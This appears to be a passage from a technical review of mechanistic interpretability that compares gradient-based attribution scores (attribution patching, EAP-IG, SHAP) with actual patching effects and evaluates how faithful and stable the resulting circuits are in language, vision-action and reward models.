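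Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear estimate gets worse further from the output, because a patch then passes through more nonlinear steps. They also suggest that reversed directions may trigger a threshold or saturation effect in π0.5. Neither suggestion explains why the estimates worked better in GR00T N1.7 than in π0.5. Depth alone can't be the reason, since GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers. The models also differ in how the action module receives the instruction, though no experiment isolates the effect of this difference. GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for reading the output of the vision-language model, while π0.5 shares its attention layers with that model.

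The metric is a squared error, and its curvature has the wrong sign to explain the failure. If the network were linear and a patch moved the predicted velocity by Δ, the metric would change by the first-order estimate plus ‖Δ‖², so the true effect could never be lower than the estimate. For reversed directions in π0.5, the true effect was far lower than the estimate.

### Normalisation and sparse autoencoder features

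Normalisation is another possible reason for attribution patching to fail, particularly in the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this with a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without normalisation. It compares attribution patching with real patches on the residual stream before each layer in three models: this one, the original, and a copy fine-tuned with normalisation left in. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate, so the errors, at least in GPT-2 small, must come mainly from other nonlinear steps, such as those in attention and the MLPs.

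Gradients and interventions should agree where a model is close to linear. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares gradient scores for a small transformer's input variables with the effect of shifting each variable by one standard deviation. The two correlated strongly, and they agreed more closely when the training data followed linear rules.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared attribution patching scores with the effects of individually patching a sample of 1,000 of the 16,384 sparse autoencoder features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Spearman correlation between scores and effects was 0.838 across the sample and above 0.95 among the 5% of features with the highest scores. The second figure is a good result for anyone looking for the top features, because restricting a comparison to a narrow range of scores usually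 lowers the correlation.

The same scores correlated at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero (zero ablation) and at 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their means. Sarkar and Deka define the score as the absolute value of a feature's gradient times its activation, averaged over prompts. The low correlation for zero ablation is puzzling, because gradient times activation is the first-order estimate of its effect. The reported p-value of 0.01 implies that the 0.36 was computed from about 50 features, so it is much less precise than the 0.838.

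### Explaining a probe and intervening on GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared scores and interventions that concern different outputs. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. They used features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sentences from film reviews.

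They first trained two probes, separate classifiers that use the features at the last token to predict whether a review is positive. The linear probe is 76% accurate, and the other, a small neural network with 32 hidden units, is 74% accurate. They then scored the features by SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation change. All three scores explain the *probe's* output.

The intervention adds a small amount to one feature at the last token, then runs the rest of GPT-2. The metric is GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". A feature can be useful to a probe even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between these two words. For example, if reviewers mention the photography mostly in films they like, a photography feature helps the probe, but the later layers of GPT-2 may use it only to predict words about cameras. A perfect explanation of the probe would then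 give a high score to a feature that has no effect on the metric.

The table gives Spearman correlations over 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed compare absolute scores with absolute effects to measure agreement on importance, and signed scores with signed effects to measure agreement on direction.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times change (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
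| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times change | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

The importance correlations of 0.256, 0.279 and 0.278 and the directional correlation of 0.410 remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Even these results are fragile, because none of the 150 tests survived correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features. Part of the mismatch between scores and interventions came from token positions. When the intervention changed a feature at every token but the scores still covered only the last one, the importance correlation for integrated gradients on the neural network fell from 0.278 to 0.152.

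### Why the direction disappeared

The near-zero directional correlations probably come from how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. For the linear probe, the score of feature j on one sentence is

wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ),

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, xⱼ is the feature's activation and μⱼ is its mean over 100 background sentences. They average this score over 2,000 other sentences and keep the sign. But both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the feature's average activation is the same in both apart from chance. The averaged score is therefore the weight multiplied by a sampling error, and its sign is close to a coin toss.

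For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.48 over the 2,000 sentences. Its score is −0.04 if its mean in the background sample is 0.50, but +0.04 if that mean is 0.46. The weight doesn't depend on which background sample is drawn, which would explain why it predicted direction much better than the scores did.

The problem also affects SHAP on the neural network. Swapping a sentence with its background sentence reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so the values average to zero over random pairs from one dataset, apart from sampling error. Averaging absolute values, as researchers usually do when summarising SHAP values over a dataset, would give a stable measure of importance, but the direction of an effect is better tested one sentence at a time.

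Xie and Al-Moubayed ran such a test on 100 sentences, this time setting features to zero. Among the features active in each sentence, that sentence's SHAP scores had an average directional correlation of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. They conclude that averaging destroys directional information. Single-sentence scores avoid the sampling problem, but their correlations are still low, so the difference between the probe's output and GPT-2's probably matters too.

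The single-sentence scores also ranked importance much better than the averaged scores, but only when the comparison included inactive features. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, and a single-sentence score reflects which features are active in that sentence. With inactive features included, the importance correlation for the linear probe was 0.414 for single-sentence scores and −0.269 for averaged scores. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.202 and 0.285, respectively.

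### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. They either appended a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested how well SHAP scores distinguished the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. The AUC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that the effect of a deletion is spread over many features, each of which changes too little to detect, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

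The insertion result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the averaged scores also reached 0.792. Those scores are the same for every sentence, so they can't reflect which word was inserted. A more likely explanation is that features that change often also tend to have high scores.

The difference between the two edits may also have a simpler explanation. An appended clause puts the sentiment word next to the last token, where the probe reads the features. A deleted word may have been much earlier in the sentence and may have had little effect on those features.

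They then measured how much each feature contributed to the edit's effect by setting it to zero in the edited sentence. SHAP scores for the sentence had a correlation of 0.536 with these contributions for insertions and 0.254 for deletions. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in only 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so it is a noisy measure of sentiment.

### Why attribution methods agree with one another

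On the neural-network probe, the correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times change, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times change. All three had much lower correlations with the measured effects. The contrast is even clearer on the linear probe, where the three methods give identical results because they are the same formula for a linear function, yet their correlation with measured importance was 0.256.

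The methods agree largely because they explain the same output, use the same activations and compare those activations with the same background. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, they also share the sampling error in the background means, which raises their agreement with one another and makes all of them less accurate.

Two methods can also agree because they divide credit in the same way, even when neither matches the patching effects. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do this for the AND and OR gates. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one of the rankings doesn't exactly match a given intervention's results.

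Some tests compare one attribution method with another, though this isn't always obvious. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against 56 features of Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had identified as important for grammatical agreement. The top 1% of their ranking contained 24 of the 56, and the top 5% contained 55. But Marks and colleagues had also scored features with gradients, so the overlap shows mainly that two gradient methods agree.

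### Direct contributions in reward models

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, a rating of a response, in place of logits. Developers use these ratings to train chat models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf compares attribution with patching in two reward models of 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. Attribution here means a projection, not a gradient method. The rating is

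r = w · h + b,

where h is the final residual-stream vector at the last token, w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. Apart from the final normalisation step, h is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. Multiplying each of these outputs by w therefore splits the rating into one share per layer, and the score is the difference between a layer's shares for the preferred and the rejected response.

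This score measures only what a layer adds directly to the rating, while patching also measures its effect through later layers. Suppose an early MLP detects that a response answers the question and writes this into the residual stream in a direction perpendicular to w. A late MLP reads it and adds 5 to the rating. The direct contributions are 0 for the early MLP and 5 for the late one, but patching either one lowers the rating by 5.

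Nadaf patched all 64 attention and MLP layers for one pair of responses in each of three categories. The Spearman correlations between absolute scores and absolute effects were:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the highest attribution scores (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). The attribution pattern is stable, since the last MLP was among the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category, but each patching result comes from a single pair.

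Nadaf explains the small patching effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. This can't apply to the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and the multiplication by w come after it, so its direct and total effects should be nearly the same. Its small patching effect probably comes from how the library handles responses of different lengths, copying activations only at positions that both texts have. If the preferred response is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, where the rating is computed, so patching the last MLP has no effect.

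The largest effects also look inflated. Patching the first MLP changed the rating by 30.31, while preferred and rejected responses in this category differed by only 6.4 on average. Because the two responses contain different words, the patch gives most positions the first MLP's output for the wrong word. This probably disrupts the whole computation instead of replacing a good response with a worse one.

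The negative correlations are therefore not evidence for or against attribution patching or integrated gradients. Attribution patching would be easy to test here, because a single backward pass from the rating gives the gradient for every layer. One could test the projection itself by patching a layer's direct contribution to the output while holding all later layers at their clean values.

### The comparisons side by side

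The table lists the correlations from this section and earlier ones. The last column gives the main difference, if any, between what the score measures and what the intervention does.

| Study | Model and units | Score | Intervention | Correlation | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, heads | Attribution patching | Patching | Pearson 0.983, Spearman 0.60 | None |
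| Zhang and Wang | Several language models, heads | Attribution patching | Patching | Kendall 0.35 to 0.72 | None |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | GR00T N1.7, layers | Attribution patching | Patching | Spearman 0.972 | None |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5, layers | Attribution patching | Patching | Spearman 0.097 | None |
| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma-2-2B, features | Attribution patching | Patching | Spearman 0.838 | None stated |
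| *DifFRACT* | Diffusion models, features | Gradient estimate | Measured influence | Median Pearson 0.76, Spearman 0.56 | None stated |
| McCann | Small transformers, ten components | Attribution patching | Mean ablation | −0.63 to 0.59 | None |
| McCann | The same | Integrated gradients, single-component path | Mean ablation | Above 0.9995 | Equal by completeness |
| Dhawan | Fly-vision model, connections | First-order, held-out mean | Held-out mean | Spearman 0.872 | None |
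| Dhawan | The same | First-order, zero | Held-out mean | Spearman 0.126 | Replacement value |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues | Image classifier, filters | Conductance | Zero ablation | Pearson 0.79 | Path and baseline |
| Im and colleagues | Two language models, edits to the residual stream | Integrated gradients, joint path | Removing one edit | Median Spearman 0.58 and 0.68 | Joint against single change |
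| Ye | Small transformers, heads and MLPs | Size of weight gradient | Mean ablation | Spearman 0.72 (reversal), 0.27 (sorting) | Score has no activation change |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | GPT-2 small, features | SHAP and gradient methods | Adding to a feature | Spearman 0.20 to 0.28 | Probe's output against GPT-2's |
| *reward-lens* | Two reward models, attention and MLP layers | Direct projection | Patching | Mean Spearman −0.256 and −0.027 | Direct against total effect |

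Only the rows without a mismatch test the approximation fairly, and attribution patching has no typical value even among these. It nearly reproduces the patching order in GR00T N1.7 but fails to do so in π0.5. The two values for Llama-3.1-70B show that the statistics aren't interchangeable. McCann's value for integrated gradients is high by construction.

A low correlation in the other rows could have several causes. Only Dhawan's two rows separate them, because those rows differ only in the replacement value used in the score. Measurement noise played little part, since Dhawan repeated every intervention three times and the repeats had rank correlations of at least 0.98.

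Different exact interventions also rank components differently, which limits how high some of these correlations could be. In Li and Janson's comparison of ablation methods on GPT-2 small, for instance, the rank correlation between counterfactual and zero-ablation effects was only 0.590, so an attribution score that perfectly reproduced the first would have had only that correlation with the second.

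## Whether the highest-ranked components reproduce the behaviour

The correlations in the previous section compare scores with the effects of patching one component at a time. To find a circuit, researchers instead keep the highest-ranked components or edges, replace everything else at once, and check whether the network still produces the behaviour. A ranking can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

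### From a ranking to a circuit

The simplest way to choose a circuit is to take the n edges with the largest absolute scores, but this often leaves some heads and MLPs without incoming or outgoing edges. A head with no incoming edges receives only reference values, so keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. If a head has no outgoing edges, nothing it computes reaches the output. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads and MLPs until all those left have both incoming and outgoing edges.

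A greedy search that works back from the output, like the one Haklay and colleagues use, found more faithful circuits than selecting the n highest-ranked components. Every component the search adds has a path to the output, though some may still have no path from the input. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores keeps those that work against the right answer. Ranking by signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but lacks those edges.

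To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt and build the input of each component v as

Σ over edges u → v of [i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u],

where i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z′_u is the output of u in the reference run, and z_u is its output in the current run. That output can differ from the clean one, because some of u's own inputs may carry reference values. If the metric is m for the circuit, b for the full model on the clean prompt and b′ on the reference prompt, then

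faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 small has b = 3.80 and b′ = 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.30 has a faithfulness of 0.60. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

The denominator of faithfulness is the total that a complete attribution divides among the components. If the components' effects added up, a circuit's faithfulness would equal its share of the total score. When components interact, the two can differ. In the earlier network with backups, M = 0.4c + (a + b − ab), the Shapley values of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A circuit of a and c has 64% of the total score but a faithfulness of 1, because b isn't needed when a is present.

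A single ranking can't always give the best circuit of every size. Suppose M = 0.4c + ab, so that a and b contribute only together. The best one-component circuit is c, with a faithfulness of 0.29, but the best two-component circuit is a and b, with 0.71. Larger circuits taken from the top of a ranking always contain the smaller ones, so no ranking can produce both.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

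In 2024, Hanna and colleagues scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small using edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and actual patching. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They hoped to recover at least 85% of the task metric with 1% to 2% of the edges. The metric was a difference in logits for the tasks on names, pronouns and capital cities, and a difference in probability for the other tasks.

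| Task | What the model must produce | Clean metric | Reference metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (John and Mary) | The recipient's name | 3.80 | 0.03 | Real patching passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6 |
| Pronouns | The stereotyped pronoun for a profession | 0.88 | −3.22 | Real patching led up to 500 edges, but both gradient methods passed 0.8 |
| Years | A later year than the one given | 0.81 | −0.46 | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
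| Capitals | The country a capital belongs to | 6.12 | −6.72 | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Agreement | A verb that matches its subject | 0.16 | −0.16 | EAP circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "Gems" for "diamonds" | 0.21 | −0.07 | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful and EAP about half |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, but it estimated patching effects better only by some measures. On all six tasks, its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the patching effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP had the higher Kendall correlation, and the difference between the two methods' estimation errors was much smaller than the errors themselves. EAP-IG's ranking overlapped more than EAP's with the patching ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG finds better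 circuits because it scores the few critical edges correctly. The Kendall correlation depends mainly on the other edges, most of which hardly matter.

Misranking one edge can disconnect a circuit, even when it is one of 32,491 edges and the error barely changes a correlation. In the agreement task, EAP scores the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP layer too low. Other studies also found attribution patching inaccurate there. As a result, many heads in EAP's circuits have no input, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning removed the entire circuit. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit had more in common with the real-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful.

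Overlap with a circuit that researchers mapped by hand is also an unreliable test of whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the heads in the hand-mapped John-and-Mary circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding circuit for the years task had a faithfulness of 51%.

Accurate scores don't guarantee a faithful circuit. On the categories task, no circuit built from real patching effects was as faithful as the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence. Real patching has no approximation error, so the shortfall must come from scoring edges one at a time or from the search. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. On the John-and-Mary task, real patching had a clear advantage when the scores used the logit difference, but not when they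 used KL divergence.

EAP-IG's advantage also doesn't seem to depend on accurate integration, since three steps worked about as well as 50. Averaging the gradients from only the clean and reference runs matched EAP-IG on every task except agreement. In the AND and OR gates, this average gives each component its Shapley value of ½. The reference gradient probably helps by measuring how much a component matters when the others are absent, which the clean gradient misses.

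### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* extends these comparisons to larger models and to multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues wanted the results not to depend on one circuit size, so they measure faithfulness f for circuits C_k with a share k of the edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and compute two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Mueller and colleagues select edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

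Both measures give little weight to small circuits. They use ten circuit sizes and join the points with straight lines, so the stretch from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half of each area. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% on would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP's and EAP-IG's on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2. A good CMD is therefore no evidence that a method finds the small circuits Hanna and colleagues wanted.

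Later entries came from a 2025 competition built on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered its circuit track:

- Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, and their hybrid averages all four sets of scores.
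- Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG but changed how it selects edges. They resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the top positive edges, chose the rest by absolute score, and replaced the greedy construction of the circuit with integer programming.
- Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from the input to the output. They remove a path's contribution at its first component, pass only the resulting change on to the next component, and continue to the output. Each edge's score is the sum over the paths that use it.

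The table gives CMD (lower is better) and CPR (higher is better) for the three model-task combinations on which Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on every edge.

| Method | GPT-2, names: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5, names: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
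| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, input path | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activation path | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| Hybrid average | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| Resampling and integer programming | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Path scores | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

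Exact patching was among the best methods on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it did far worse than EAP-IG, which is meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second reason can't fully explain the result, since the trained mask accounts for many edges at once and wasn't the best method either.

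Exact patching also did badly on a small model with a known circuit, where its AUC for identifying the correct edges was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the ranking puts correct edges near the bottom. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, close to EAP's 0.73, so the signs of the scores may be part of the problem.

The hybrid average had the highest CPR in all three columns. The table overstates its lead on GPT-2, because the baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set, while the competition used a private one. On the private set, exact patching scored 2.39 and the hybrid scored 2.43. Resampling and integer programming gave strong CMD scores on most tasks but did poorly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

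Path scoring worked well only on GPT-2. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers and therefore many more possible paths.

### How stable the circuits are

A faithful circuit may still be one of many. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much circuits change when the prompts or settings change. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When EAP was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

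Next, they drew 100 random samples from each dataset, with replacement, and built an EAP-IG circuit from each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models, including Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share 72% of their edges. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

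Méloux and colleagues attribute this instability to noisy scores, but averaging should remove much of that noise. If an edge's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The edges whose inclusion varies are probably those near the cut-off, where a small change in score decides whether an edge is included. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted measure of overlap might reveal a stable core.

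Newly generated datasets gave a higher overlap (0.790), as did paraphrased prompts (0.799). This is odd, since a new sample of the same size should vary about as much as a resampled one. The averages may not be comparable. The paraphrasing test, for instance, left out the agreement task, on which circuits were least faithful.

Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues built circuits with seven combinations of settings and compared each with the most typical of the seven. On the years task, one circuit had 10 edges and the typical one had 28. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared only three edges. Yet they were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts respectively. On the John-and-Mary task, two circuits shared a single edge (Jaccard index 0.071), but this is less informative because both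 disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour can be expected to differ.

Different circuits can be equally faithful when a network has redundant components. In the network with backups, a and c reproduce the behaviour fully, and so do b and c. These two circuits have a Jaccard index of only 1/3, although neither contains an error. A faithful circuit can therefore leave out a backup. Instability could come from redundancy as well as from noise, and Méloux and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results. They suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

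### Consistent or specific, but not both

Even a stable circuit may provide little information about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. They did this once with heads and MLP layers as the components and once with individual neurons. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

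They then measured consistency, which is the share of a single prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit. They also measured the specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop when the other tasks' circuits are set to zero.

| Components | Score | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
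| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers are mostly the same from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur across prompts. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

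The larger components have low specificity partly because of how the experiment selects them. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so 10% is about 23 components. MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, so a typical circuit contains around 22 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Any two sets of 22 share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Setting so many layers to zero would probably impair performance on almost any task.

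Li and Subramani found that some components were specific to addition. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing such components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less (average Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). On single prompts, the two methods' scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.36. These experiments test only whether a circuit is necessary, so they don't show which method's circuits would better reproduce the behaviour on their own.

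### Ranking heads without a reference prompt

All the gradient scores so far need a reference prompt, and the circuit depends on which one the researcher chooses. Spectral circuit analysis, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Patching*, uses paraphrases instead:

1. Take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradient of the task's loss over the paraphrases. These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations.
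2. For the heads of each layer, find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared length of the 100 gradients. (This uses the singular value decomposition.)
3. Score each head by its share in those directions, multiplied by how closely the layer's gradients point the same way from example to example.

The method scores MLP weights in the same way. On GPT-2 small, its rankings of heads did about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG in a test that patches the top K heads together and measures how much of the gap between the clean and reference metrics remains. On the John-and-Mary task, all ten of its highest-ranked heads belong to the hand-mapped circuit of 26 heads, as do all of EAP-IG's top ten. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from the circuit.

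This score has no baseline and contains no change in activation, so it doesn't estimate the effect of any patch. It still finds similar heads, which suggests that a ranking can be useful for choosing a circuit without predicting the effects of single patches. However, ranking heads by the size of the weight gradient alone, much as Ye did for small transformers, was little better than ordering them at random.

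Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their test also needs reference prompts, even though the score doesn't. Their formulas describe restoring clean activations in the reference run, but the caption to their main results describes putting reference activations into the clean run. These two tests can favour different components, as the AND and OR gates show.

Their method also separates components shared across tasks from task-specific ones, which may avoid the overlap that Li and Subramani found. It assigned seven heads to the John-and-Mary task alone, and six of them are in the hand-mapped circuit. Restoring the directions associated with the task-specific set raised the logit difference by 0.67 on that task and on none of the other eleven.

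### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The most serious objection to all of these comparisons is that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested published circuits with different ablations. Faithfulness was substantially higher when the edges outside the John-and-Mary circuit were replaced than when the nodes outside it were. It also changed with the replacement value and with whether the circuit specified token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Under mean ablation, faithfulness was higher when the mean was computed over more prompts.

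Node ablation can give a different result from edge ablation because keeping two nodes also keeps every connection between them. Suppose head A adds 3 to the metric directly and also feeds head B, which adds 1 on its own but contributes −1 when it receives A's signal. With both nodes intact, the metric is 2. If the circuit includes only the edges from A and B to the output, edge ablation cuts the connection from A to B and the metric is 4. If the full model's metric is 2 and its reference value is 0, the same two heads have a faithfulness of 1 under node ablation and 2 under edge ablation.

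Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. If the researchers who mapped the John-and-Mary circuit had used a different one, they might have included different edges and described a different algorithm.

This is a good reason not to compare faithfulness scores across studies, but it doesn't make the test arbitrary. Calling a set of edges a circuit means claiming that they are enough to produce the behaviour when everything else carries specific replacement values, so the claim is incomplete unless it names those values. In the Barcelona example, a circuit tested with Beijing activations needs only the parts that handle the city, while one tested with zeros must also process the prompt's layout. The first circuit can pass its own test and fail the test with zeros without contradiction, because the two tests check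 different claims.

The failures under mean ablation in *Circuit Condensation* show that this method doesn't always give results similar to patching from reference prompts, although Hanna and colleagues expected it to. A circuit that stays faithful under several kinds of replacement activation supports a broader claim than one tested with only one kind.

Replacing everything outside the circuit is the most direct test of whether the highest-ranked components reproduce the behaviour. For a given circuit and ablation, it takes only one reference run and one modified run per prompt. A correlation with patching effects concerns changes to one edge at a time, which can reveal little about the effect of keeping 200 edges and replacing 32,291, as EAP's circuits for the agreement task show. Overlap with a hand-mapped circuit assumes that the hand-mapped circuit is right.
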